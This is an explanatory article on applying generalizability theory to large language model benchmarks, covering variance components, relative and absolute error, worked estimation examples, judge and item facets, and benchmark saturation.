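# Generalizability theory and how much of a model's intended quality benchmarks cover

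## What a benchmark score stands for, and how generalizability theory splits it

Generalizability theory is a statistical method from educational measurement. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in test scores comes from real differences between test takers, and how much comes from the particular questions, graders and occasions used. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are tested on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish the scores, and leaderboards rank the models by them.

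People who read a leaderboard usually draw conclusions that go well beyond the test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a typical case in which researchers declare a method better because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench, a benchmark where another language model grades the answers. Hardly anyone cares about those particular questions or that grader for their own sake. Readers take the 7.4 to stand for how well the model would answer similar questions under any sensible grader, and many take it to stand for something wider, such as helpfulness.

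Such a conclusion can fail in three ways. The score may lack precision, so that repeating the evaluation in the same way would give 7.1 or 7.7. It may be precise but not carry over to similar tests, so that the model would lose its rank with other questions of the same kind or another grader. Or it may carry over to every similar test but have poor coverage, meaning that it reflects only a small part of the quality people had in mind. For example, a benchmark of school mathematics could rank models stably and match the rankings of every other school mathematics benchmark, yet provide little information about their ability in research mathematics. The inventors of generalizability theory designed it to deal with precision and carry-over. Judging coverage requires assumptions, or data from outside the benchmark.

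Measurement specialists have long called these concerns reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use, according to the professional standards that Shepard (2016) quotes and regards as the consensus. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong.

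### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach, models an observed score as X = T + E, a true score plus an error. The single term E includes everything that might have made the score differ. This is enough to estimate how noisy a test is, but not to work out what to change.

Shavelson and Webb (1981) illustrate this difficulty in *Generalizability Theory* with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke with twenty survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for psychiatric impairment. On the anxiety scale, real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Disagreement between the interviewers about which survivors were worse off had a variance of 1.82, while the same kind of disagreement between the raters had a variance of only 0.27. Anyone planning a second study would therefore want more interviewers but would not need more raters,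 which a single error term would have hidden.

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963, subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". In 1972, they and Nanda expanded it into a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020) write in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from that book, though its origins could be traced to the 1920s. Recent studies of language models tend to cite a later textbook, Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001), for their formulas.

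### Objects, facets and universes

An analysis starts from the object of measurement, which is whatever the analyst wants to use the scores to distinguish. In a school test, it is the student. On a benchmark, it is normally the model, though published studies differ. Anand's objects are 42 "systems", each a model under one of three prompt configurations. According to Anand, earlier applications to language models took the individual question as the object, and so addressed the quality of annotation. In Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the objects are requests written by learners of English, and language models grade them. Because the objects differ, a variance figure from one of these studies has no direct counterpart in the others.

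Everything else about the test that could have been different belongs to a facet, which Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, defines as a set of similar conditions of measurement. The items (single questions or tasks) form one facet, and the judges (the people or models that score the answers) form another. Prompt wordings (the instructions that accompany an item) and repeated runs can also be facets.

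The universe of admissible observations is all the combinations of conditions that an investigator would accept. The theory has no rule for deciding which conditions to accept. In Brennan's module, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another is interested in high school teachers. Neither is mistaken, but results from one universe may be of little use to someone interested in the other. Kishore applies a similar limit to prompt wordings. A paraphrase of the grading instructions that adds a new criterion is a different instrument, and averaging over both wordings would mix two measurements.

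The universe of generalization is the set of conditions over which a score is supposed to hold. It can be narrower than the universe of admissible observations, as when a study varied both items and judges but a user cares about only one judge. A model's universe score is its expected score over the whole universe of generalization. Cronbach and his co-authors described it, for people, as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". They avoided the term "true score" because a person has a different universe score in every universe, which is also true of a model.

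Facets can be crossed or nested. Two facets are crossed when every condition of one is paired with every condition of the other. Anand had the same nine judges score the answers to every item, which crosses judges with items. Items in that study are nested within benchmarks, because each question belongs to only one benchmark, such as MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. Crossed data let an analyst separate more sources of variation, because nesting makes some of them impossible to tell apart.

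A facet is also either random or fixed, depending on what the investigator wants to conclude. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how testing conditions affect safety scores, tested models on four benchmarks and with four scaffolds, which are the software that steers a model through a task. The researchers treated both facets as random because they wanted to know whether a model would keep its position if either changed. A fixed facet suits a laboratory that always grades its benchmark with the same panel of three judges and only wants to know what that panel would decide. Disagreement among the judges about which answers are better then stops counting as error.

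Treating a facet as fixed instead of random can change the generalizability coefficient (defined below). In Kishore's simulated data, a design with four prompt wordings and three judging models has a coefficient of .93 when the judging models are random and .98 when they are fixed. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to those three judges. Brennan's module points out that fixing every facet would be absurd, because no condition could change and error would be zero by definition.

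### Models by items

The simplest design has one facet. Every model answers every item, and an answer earns a score X. The theory splits that score into four parts:

X = μ + m + i + mi

Here μ is the average over all models and items, and m is how far a model's universe score lies above or below that average. The item effect i is positive for an easy item and negative for a hard one. The remainder, mi, is the model-by-item interaction, which is how much better or worse the model did on the item than its general level and the item's difficulty predict. A model that has memorised a question would have a large positive mi on that question. If each model answers each item only once, mi also includes the luck of that single run, and no calculation can separate this luck from the interaction.

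Treating models and items as random draws makes the parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(mi)

The variance component σ²(m) is the universe-score variance, the real spread between models. The component σ²(i) measures how much items differ in difficulty, and σ²(mi) measures how much the ranking of the models depends on the item.

The two terms that involve items behave very differently in a ranking. Suppose models A and B both answer item i. Subtracting one score from the other gives

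X(A) − X(B) = [m(A) − m(B)] + [mi(A) − mi(B)]

The average μ and the item effect i cancel in the difference between the two models' scores, because μ is common to both and a hard item lowers both scores by the same amount. Unusually hard questions would therefore lower every score on the leaderboard without changing the order. The interaction does not cancel, so if the sampled questions happen to suit B, B may finish ahead even though A has the higher universe score.

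Which of the two is larger has to be measured. In a Californian science assessment of 1989–1990, students worked through five practical tasks, including classifying leaves and finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* reports variance components of .298 for students, .092 for tasks and .493 for the student-by-task interaction. The tasks differed only modestly in difficulty, but the students' rank order changed considerably from task to task, and this interaction was larger than the real differences between students. Brennan found the same pattern in almost all published practical assessments.

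### Relative error, absolute error and the two coefficients

Benchmarks report averages over many items, and averaging over n items divides each item-related component by n. How much error is left depends on the use of the score. Someone choosing between models needs only their order, so only the interaction does harm. This is relative error, with variance

σ²(δ) = σ²(mi) / n

Someone who needs the level itself, say because a company will release a model only if it answers 80% of questions correctly, also suffers from an unluckily hard or easy set of items. Absolute error is the full difference between the observed score and the universe score, and its variance is

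σ²(Δ) = σ²(i) / n + σ²(mi) / n

Each kind of error has its own summary coefficient. The generalizability coefficient goes with ranking and the dependability index with score levels:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

Both run from 0 to 1. Φ can never exceed Eρ², since absolute error contains everything in relative error plus the item effect. (The names are not quite uniform: Stanford AIMS Lab at one point gives the name "generalizability coefficient" to a ratio with item variance in the denominator, and elsewhere uses the standard form above.)

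Suppose a benchmark's items are scored right or wrong, with σ²(m) = .01, σ²(i) = .06 and σ²(mi) = .12. Universe scores then have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the square root of σ²(m).

| Items | σ²(δ) | σ²(Δ) | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1200 | .1800 | .08 | .05 |
| 100 | .0012 | .0018 | .89 | .85 |
| 400 | .0003 | .00045 | .97 | .96 |

Even with a coefficient of .89, the gap between two models on the same 100 items has a standard error of about five percentage points (the square root of twice .0012), so a three-point lead would be weak evidence that the leading model is better.

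The coefficient also depends on which models are in the study. Suppose the same 100 items were used to compare only models of nearly equal strength, with σ²(m) at .001 instead of .01. Relative error would stay the same, but Eρ² would drop to .45. Similarly, in Anand's data, real differences among ten current frontier models made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the score variance on three of the four item sets. A high coefficient from a mixed group of old and new models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark can reliably distinguish the top two.

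All of this assumes that the models answered the same items. If each model gets its own set, items are nested within models, and item effects no longer cancel when models are compared. Relative error then becomes as large as absolute error, as the National Council on Measurement in Education's teaching slides, *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, show. A leaderboard has this problem if it tests this year's models on new questions but keeps last year's scores for older models.

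Generalizability theory uses two kinds of study. In a G study (G for generalizability), researchers collect scores under deliberately varied conditions and estimate the variance components, usually with a crossed design and as wide a universe as is practical. In a D study (D for decision), the analyst picks a universe of generalization and a number of items, then uses those components to calculate the error and coefficients that such a test would have, as in the table for 1, 100 and 400 items. More facets add terms to the formulas but don't change the logic.

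### The universe score and the intended quality

Eρ² has a second reading that helps to place coverage. It is, to a good approximation, the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. Coverage can take the same form, as the squared correlation across models between the benchmark score and the intended quality. If the measurement error has nothing to do with that quality, the two are linked by a product:

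coverage = Eρ² × (squared correlation between universe score and intended quality)

Suppose the invented benchmark's universe score shares half its variance with the quality people care about. Coverage is then about .45 with 100 items and about .49 with 400, and adding more items can't raise it above .50. A G study estimates Eρ², but it can't estimate the other factor, the proportion of shared variance, without scores sampled from the target universe, the one that would represent the intended quality in full.

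Kishore's simulation shows how a flaw in that other factor can go unnoticed. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated machine ratings but not the simulated human ones. The machine ratings had a coefficient of .93 and correlated .88 with the human average, which would satisfy most reviewers. Only a separate regression on length revealed the bias, which was 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Because every simulated judge rewarded length, the preference became part of the universe-score variance and helped raise Eρ². Kishore therefore follows the validity theorist Michael Kane in treating a G study as evidence only for generalization.

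## Estimating the variance components and projecting other designs

The variance components in the last numerical example (.01, .06 and .12) were invented. In a real G study, the analyst has to estimate the components from a table of scores. For a small table with no missing scores, this takes only arithmetic.

### One table by hand

Suppose three models each answer four items once, and a judge marks every answer out of ten.

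| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The usual method is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Brennan (2003) describes in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* as by far the most common in the field. It starts with how far the averages spread around the grand mean of 5. The model means differ from the grand mean by 2, 0 and −2, and the squares of these differences add up to 8. Each model mean is an average of four scores, so the sum of squares for models is 4 × 8 = 32. The item means differ from the grand mean by 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the squares add up to 10. Each item mean is an average of three scores, so the sum of squares for items is 3 × 10 = 30.

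The residual is the part of each score that the two means don't explain. B's expected score on item 2 is its own mean plus the item's mean, minus the overall mean, or 5 + 4 − 5 = 4. B scored 5, so the residual is +1. B also has a residual of −1 on item 4, C has −1 on item 2 and +1 on item 4, and the other eight residuals are 0. The squared residuals add up to 4.

Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that could vary independently, gives a mean square.

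| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 32 | 2 | 16 | σ²(mi) + 4σ²(m) |
| Items | 30 | 3 | 10 | σ²(mi) + 3σ²(i) |
| Residual | 4 | 6 | 0.667 | σ²(mi) |

The model means differ partly because the models differ, and partly because these four items happened to suit some models better than others. The mean square for models therefore contains both components, and the analyst has to subtract the second:

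σ²(mi) = 0.667

σ²(m) = (16 − 0.667) / 4 = 3.83

σ²(i) = (10 − 0.667) / 3 = 3.11

For a test of four items, relative error variance is 0.667 / 4 = 0.167, and absolute error variance is (3.11 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.944. The coefficients follow:

Eρ² = 3.83 / (3.83 + 0.167) = 0.96

Φ = 3.83 / (3.83 + 0.944) = 0.80

The gap between them comes entirely from the item component of 3.11, which counts as error only in Φ. This test is therefore better at picking the best of the three models than at establishing whether A's level is really 7, because the standard error of a level is almost one point (the square root of 0.944).

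The published averages of 7, 5 and 3 have a variance of 4.00, which exceeds 3.83 by the relative error. The spread of scores on a leaderboard therefore overstates, on average, the real spread between models. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same inflation for abilities estimated one model at a time. NCME points out that, for a complete table with one facet, Eρ² is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient familiar from psychology.

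### When an estimate comes out negative

The subtraction can give a negative estimate. If the three model means had been nearly equal, with a mean square of 0.4, σ²(m) would have been (0.4 − 0.667) / 4 = −0.07. A real variance can't be negative, but estimates scatter around the true value, and some fall below zero when the true value is close to zero. According to NCME, the usual practice is to set such an estimate to zero in later calculations, and a larger sample may remove the problem. Anand uses zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps the negative value when adding up error, since rounding it up to zero would overstate the total.

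A negative value can also mean that the scoring rule doesn't fit the model. Suppose the judge ranked the three answers to each item first, second and third instead of marking them out of ten. Every item would then have the same mean, so the mean square for items would be zero and the estimate of σ²(i) would be negative. More data would not help, because ranks within an item contain no information about its difficulty.

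### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

Analysts of larger studies usually leave the arithmetic to software. Kishore and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, both use lmer, a function in the lme4 package for the programming language R. For the table above, the user would write:

`score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | item)`

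The first 1 stands for the grand mean. The terms in brackets give each model and each item its own shift from that mean, which the software treats as a draw from a normal distribution with an unknown variance. These shifts are crossed random effects, and their variances are σ²(m) and σ²(i). The residual contains the remaining variation.

The function builds a criterion from the formula and the data, then searches for the variances that optimise it (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014, *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*). By default the criterion is the restricted likelihood, so the method is called restricted maximum likelihood (REML). The restricted likelihood measures how probable the observed differences between scores would be under a given set of variances, after setting the grand mean aside. This corrects for having estimated the mean from the same data, much as dividing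 by n − 1 does for an ordinary variance.

In a complete table, REML gives the same answer as ANOVA unless a component comes out negative. Kishore's two sets of estimates agreed to three decimals. REML also works on tables with gaps. If C's score on item 3 went missing, C's mean would drop from 3 to 2.33 because the lost item was an easy one, and the hand formulas would count the drop as a difference between models. REML uses the individual scores, so it adjusts for how easy the missing item was. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001. ANOVA users normally cut the data down to a complete block instead, which can discard a lot of usable data. In one of Anand's datasets, a judge returned so many empty replies that Anand had to drop that judge and 12 of the 50 items.

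Random deletion is a mild test, though. If a model's output tends to break off on the questions it would have got wrong, the remaining scores are too high, and REML cannot detect the bias.

REML also never returns a negative variance component. Where ANOVA would give one, lmer typically prints zero and warns of a "singular" fit. The same warning appears when a statistical model has more parameters than the data can support (*Parsimonious Mixed Models*, 2015). A zero may therefore mean either that a facet has no effect or that the study was too small to measure it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had this problem when they analyzed more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They attributed about 9% of the variance in scores to who had contributed the model. A richer version of their analysis gave 12%, but its fit was singular,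 and they reported it only in an appendix.

The ordinary chi-squared test doesn't apply when testing whether a variance component is zero, because zero is the lowest value a variance can take. Stanford AIMS Lab give the correct reference distribution, under which the p-value for a single component is half the ordinary one. They also recommend the more practical criterion of keeping a term if it changes the reliability or the ranking, not merely because it is statistically significant.

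Bayesian estimation uses the same model of the scores but adds a prior for each variance, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the scores. It produces a posterior, a distribution of the values that remain plausible afterward. The posterior is useful because Eρ² is a ratio of several uncertain components. Each draw from the posterior gives one value of the ratio, and many draws give an interval for it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of the gap between language models' abilities and their intended impact, reports coefficients calculated this way.

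The prior matters most when a facet has few conditions. In the simulations in *Comparing hyperprior distributions to estimate variance component* (2020), a half-t prior, which favours small variances without ruling out large ones, did better than a uniform prior. Slightly increasing the number of raters made more difference than the choice between these priors.

NCME regards the three methods as nearly interchangeable unless some estimates are negative. ANOVA suits complete tables and analyses that repeat the same fit many times. Anand chose it because he had 600 to 800 simulated datasets to refit, but considers REML better for a single definitive fit. REML is the natural choice when cells are missing. The case for Bayesian estimation is strongest when a facet has only a handful of conditions or a component lies near zero, because a single best value is then least informative. Not all specialists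 agree, even in those cases. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* compares methods on data with planned gaps and favours maximum likelihood with simulated confidence intervals, partly because of convergence and computing time.

### Projecting a design with several facets

A D study with several facets follows one rule. The name of each component lists the facets it involves, and the analyst divides the component by the number of conditions averaged over in each of them. The number of models never enters, because a model's score is not an average over other models. Relative error is the sum of all the terms that combine m with at least one facet. If n(j) judges score every answer to n(i) items, and each judge does so in n(r) separate runs, then

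σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mj)/n(j) + σ²(mij)/[n(i)n(j)] + σ²(e)/[n(i)n(j)n(r)]

Here σ²(mj) is large if judges favour different models, σ²(mij) is large if those preferences vary from item to item, and σ²(e) is the noise between runs. The absolute error variance also includes σ²(i)/n(i), σ²(j)/n(j) and σ²(ij)/[n(i)n(j)].

Runs have no separate interaction with the models because the first run in one cell has nothing in common with the first run in another. The formula also assumes that a new run means asking the judge again about the same answer, as in Anand's study. If the model instead writes a new answer for each run and all the judges score it, their scores share the chance variation in that answer's quality. Adding judges doesn't average out this variation, so it needs a separate term, divided only by n(i)n(r).

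Brennan illustrates the rule with an essay test, where students are the objects and raters are the judges. The variance components are .25 for students, .15 for the student-by-question interaction, .04 for the student-by-rater interaction, and .12 for the three-way interaction combined with noise. With three questions and two raters, relative error is .15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09. The other two rows below apply the same components to larger tests.

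| Essay questions | Raters | Ratings per student | σ²(δ) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | .090 | .74 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | .070 | .78 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | .055 | .82 |

The two larger tests need equally many ratings, but doubling the questions helps more because the largest error component belongs to them.

A D study can also rearrange the design. NCME uses the same variance components but gives each of the three questions its own pair of raters. There are still six ratings, but they come from six raters instead of two, and Eρ² rises from .74 to .76. A benchmark could likewise assign different judges to each item, provided that it uses the same assignment for every model.

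All such projections assume that the added conditions resemble those in the G study. Messing tested projections of this kind on 1,000 simulated datasets. When the data followed the assumed model, the D study identified the most useful design change every time. When Messing broke the assumptions in several ways, the bias was 9% or less. Neither result applies to a planned test whose items differ in kind from those in the pilot.

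### Where the estimates mislead

In the worked table each model answered each item only once, so the 0.667 could be real interaction, noise or a mixture. The distinction doesn't matter for another test with one run per item, because both parts shrink together as items are added. It does matter when deciding whether to add a second run, which would halve relative error from 0.167 to 0.083 if the whole 0.667 were noise but leave it unchanged if the 0.667 were all interaction. lmer reports the two together in a row labelled "Residual". Asking it for a separate model-by-item term produces an error, because there would be as many effects as scores.

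Anand collected three runs of every judgment to separate the two, but at first got a noise component of zero because the service that relayed the calls had been storing replies and returned an identical copy in 99.8% of the repeated cells. An analyst who gets a noise component of exactly zero should check the raw replies before concluding that a judge is perfectly consistent.

Having few models also makes the estimate of σ²(m) imprecise, which the standard output doesn't show. With three models, σ²(m) has two degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval around the estimate of 3.83 runs from roughly 0.9 to 158, and the interval for Eρ² runs from .70 to above .99. By default, lmer prints no intervals, and its "Std.Dev." column is the square root of each variance, not a measure of its uncertainty. Adding models improves precision slowly. With 42 systems, Anand's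 interval for the system component was still wider than the estimate itself, although the smallest difference the test could detect, which doesn't depend on that component, was known to within about 7%.

Studies usually include even fewer judges and prompt wordings than models. Kishore's simulation had three judging models and four wordings. The variance component for judge severity was .077 (interval .020 to 4.136), and the one for wordings was .053 (interval .016 to .996). Both enter Φ but not Eρ². For a design with all three judges, all four wordings and one run, Kishore projects a Φ of .90. Replacing the judge component with its upper limit of 4.136 lowers Φ to about .43.

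The estimate for the interaction between responses and judges, .154 with an interval from .126 to .191, looks much more precise because 120 responses contributed to it. The narrow interval depends on the assumption that other judges would disagree about as much as these three did. For the wording facet, Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which are easy to write. For judges, where few suitable models exist, the advice is to report intervals, consider Bayesian estimation or treat the panel as fixed. A Bayesian analysis would show the uncertainty more fully but would not remove it. The simulation for *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* used Bayesian estimation throughout, and small numbers of raters were still the main source of bias.

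When answers are scored right or wrong, an analyst can split the variance of the zeros and ones directly, on the probability scale, or work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose one model answers an easy item correctly 95% of the time and a harder one 62% of the time, and another does so 88% and 38% of the time. The gap between the models grows from 7 points to 24, which is an interaction between model and item on the probability scale. On the logit scale the gap is nearly the same for both items, so there is almost no interaction. The shares of variance therefore depend on the scale, though the largest source may be the same on both. Items were still the largest source in Messing's logit analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

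A missing residual row in the output is a clue to the scale. A logit model fitted with glmer, the companion function for right-or-wrong data, has no such row because the likelihood already includes the chance variation in each answer. Percentages calculated from the model's rows therefore omit that variation and make the signal look larger. For a benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers, the probability scale is appropriate for predicting error because the published average is on that scale.

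Finally, the calculations treat the models as independent draws, but on public leaderboards they often aren't. Many entries are fine-tunes (versions of a model with further training), merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it inflates precision and tilts the results towards the largest families. If A and B in the worked table were fine-tunes of one base model, the study would contain two independent cases, not three. The lmer output lists the number of groups for each term, which a reader can compare with the number of base models. An analyst can add a term for the base model, with its variants nested within it.

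Counting repeat samples of a system as separate systems mainly distorts the intervals and may hardly change the estimates. One of Anand's item sets included 23 such samples. Leaving them out lowered the highest Eρ² that a single judge could reach with unlimited items only from .746 to .735.

### Changing the object changes the question

The worked table can also yield a coefficient for its columns. If the items are the object of measurement, σ²(i) becomes the signal and the models become a facet with three conditions:

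Eρ² = 3.11 / (3.11 + 0.667/3) = 0.93

This coefficient indicates whether another three models would put the items in the same order of difficulty. A test builder may want to know that, but it doesn't help decide whether A is better than B. The component σ²(m) doesn't appear in the formula, so the coefficient would still be 0.93 if all three models had the same universe score.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, the object of measurement is a combination of an item and an observation, and the facets are language models and prompts. A high coefficient there means that the choice of language model makes little difference to how the combinations compare. That would be a problem for a leaderboard, which is supposed to show differences between models. Messing instead examines how precisely a study estimates the grand mean. Item difficulty cancels in a ranking but counts fully as error in the grand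 mean, and in the MMLU analysis it made up about four fifths of that mean's variance.

Even "the model" can be ambiguous as the object of measurement. Anand's 42 systems come from only 14 models, and on MT-Bench the prompt configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems. If the object is the system, all of the variance between systems counts as signal, and the highest Eρ² that one judge could reach with unlimited items is .600. If the object is the model, that limit falls to .404. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge, it falls from .706 to .567. Someone who uses the ranking to choose a model but will write their own prompts needs the lower figures.

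## Items: how much depends on which questions were drawn

Every benchmark has items, though some have no judge and many use a single prompt wording. The models might have ranked in a different order on other items of the same kind. The model-by-item component, σ²(mi), measures how much the order depends on which items were drawn.

### What the component contains

Part of σ²(mi) comes from differences in specific knowledge. Two equally strong models may have seen different material in training, one more organic chemistry and the other more contract law, so each scores higher than expected on that subject. A model may also have memorised a question, which raises its score on that question only. Some questions also favour a whole family of models. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of mathematics items written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation. Models that saw more LaTeX in training may score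 higher on those items without being better at mathematics.

A G study adds all of this into one number, so analysts need other checks to find the items responsible. To check for family effects, they group models by total score and compare how often each family answers the item correctly within a group. Psychometricians call a gap between equally strong models from different families differential item functioning. To check for memorised questions, analysts can use the outfit statistic, which averages the squared difference between actual and predicted scores, with each square divided by the expected variance. It should be about 1. If a weak model with a predicted 5% chance answers correctly, its term in the average is .95² / (.05 × .95) = 19, so a few such successes make the item stand out. Neither check works if every model has memorised the question, because the question then looks easy.

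In a study with one run per item, σ²(mi) also includes random variation between runs, which can be the largest part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and usually found more variation from answering the same questions again than from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the answers, so real interaction would make up less than a fifth of a single-run σ²(mi). But the balance depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the questions mattered more when Wang made the models' answers less random.

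### How the error shrinks with more items

When models A and B answer the same n items, item difficulty cancels and the gap between their averages has an error variance of 2σ²(mi)/n. If they answer different items, the variance is 2[σ²(i) + σ²(mi)]/n. The table uses the invented benchmark from earlier, with σ²(i) = .06 and σ²(mi) = .12. Errors are in percentage points.

| Items | Standard error of the gap, same items | Standard error of the gap, different items | Lead needed at the 95% level, same items |
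|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The variance falls as 1/n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Confirming a three-point lead would take about 1,000 items, and a one-point lead more than 9,000.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the same quantities from ordinary sampling theory. He treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", which is a universe of generalization with items as its only facet. To get the standard error of one model's score, he divides the variance of its item scores by the number of questions and takes the square root. This corresponds to absolute error. To compare two models, he recommends first taking the difference between their scores on each item, which removes the item difficulty common to both.

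Wang's measurements give a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models on the same items is about as large as that of one model's score. In terms of variance components, σ²(i) and the single-run σ²(mi) are about equal. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, a model would then need a lead of about ten points for the difference to be statistically significant when scores are near 50%, and some benchmarks for AI agents have fewer tasks than that. Wang allows that one success can be convincing if guessing was practically impossible, as with an important open research problem.

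### What an item-sampling interval leaves out

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles published up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. When recent papers report an interval, it is most often for item sampling. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment training, reports intervals from 2,000 random resamples of its prompts or items, which the researchers say leave out noise in the judge's labels and differences between training runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports intervals from resampling its vignettes but not its prompt wordings.

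Resampling items can't reveal a judge's preference for one model, because the preference is present in every resample. Suppose the choice of judge shifts the gap between two models with a standard deviation of two points. In the invented benchmark with 100 items, a nominal 95% interval would still contain the true gap about 93% of the time. With 10,000 items, the interval would be ten times narrower but the judge's shift would be just as large, so the interval would contain the true gap only about 36% of the time. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The conventional intervals contained the right value less often as more data went into them.

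Even when an interval accounts only for items, a report should state which accuracy it estimates. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Items are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy, so the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Among 22 frontier models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

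Generalized accuracy also assumes that the items resemble a random sample from some larger set of questions. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were already at hand. For most benchmarks, then, "similar questions" means questions that the same authors might have collected in the same way.

### Items that share a source

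The 1/n rule also assumes that the items are independent. If scores on different items have an average correlation of r beyond what the models' general level explains, n items are worth only

n(effective) = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/r. Reading tests are an obvious case, since they ask several questions about each passage. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without a correction for such groups. The last column below converts his results into an equivalent number of independent items.

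| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Uncorrected error (points) | Corrected error (points) | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 items |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 items |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 items |

These errors are for a single model's score. When two models are compared, a passage's overall difficulty affects both scores and cancels out, so passages add error only through the model-by-passage interaction. Suppose that 400 items come from 40 passages, and that this interaction accounts for .03 of the invented σ²(mi) of .12. Relative error is then .03/40 + .09/400 = .00098, more than three times the .0003 for independent items. Asking ten times as many questions about the same 40 passages would lower it only to .00077, while spreading the original 400 questions over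 80 passages would lower it to .00060.

An analyst can estimate these terms with a mixed model. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), giving each group of items its own random shift reproduces Miller's correction for a single score if items are equally correlated in every group. Miller's formula holds without that condition. To compare models, the analyst has to let the shift differ from model to model.

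Items can also be dependent without any visible grouping. For example, two questions written from the same template may stay correlated after an analyst subtracts what each model's ability predicts. Even a small share of such pairs matters, because a long test has many pairs. If one pair in a hundred correlated at .20 and the rest at zero, the average correlation r would be .002, and 1,000 items would give only about as much information as 330 independent items.

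Benchmark builders often collect items by subject. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 academic subjects, and questions within a subject share a topic, source and format. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) puts the effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042", but it studies what makes questions difficult, so its figure doesn't directly apply to ranking models. If a user cares about exactly these subjects, the subjects are fixed and only the choice of questions within them causes error. If the subjects stand for academic knowledge in general, only adding subjects reduces the error from any model-by-subject interaction.

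That interaction looks small across a wide range of models. Paquin and Jain estimate from 1,000 models that ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) correlates at .965 with ability in the other subjects. The interaction still affects which models are selected as the best, where differences between models are smaller. Picking the best 50 models by overall score instead of by STEM score replaced about 22% of them.

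### When nearly every answer is correct

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models' scores are close to the highest observed. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error and turned the result into an index. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

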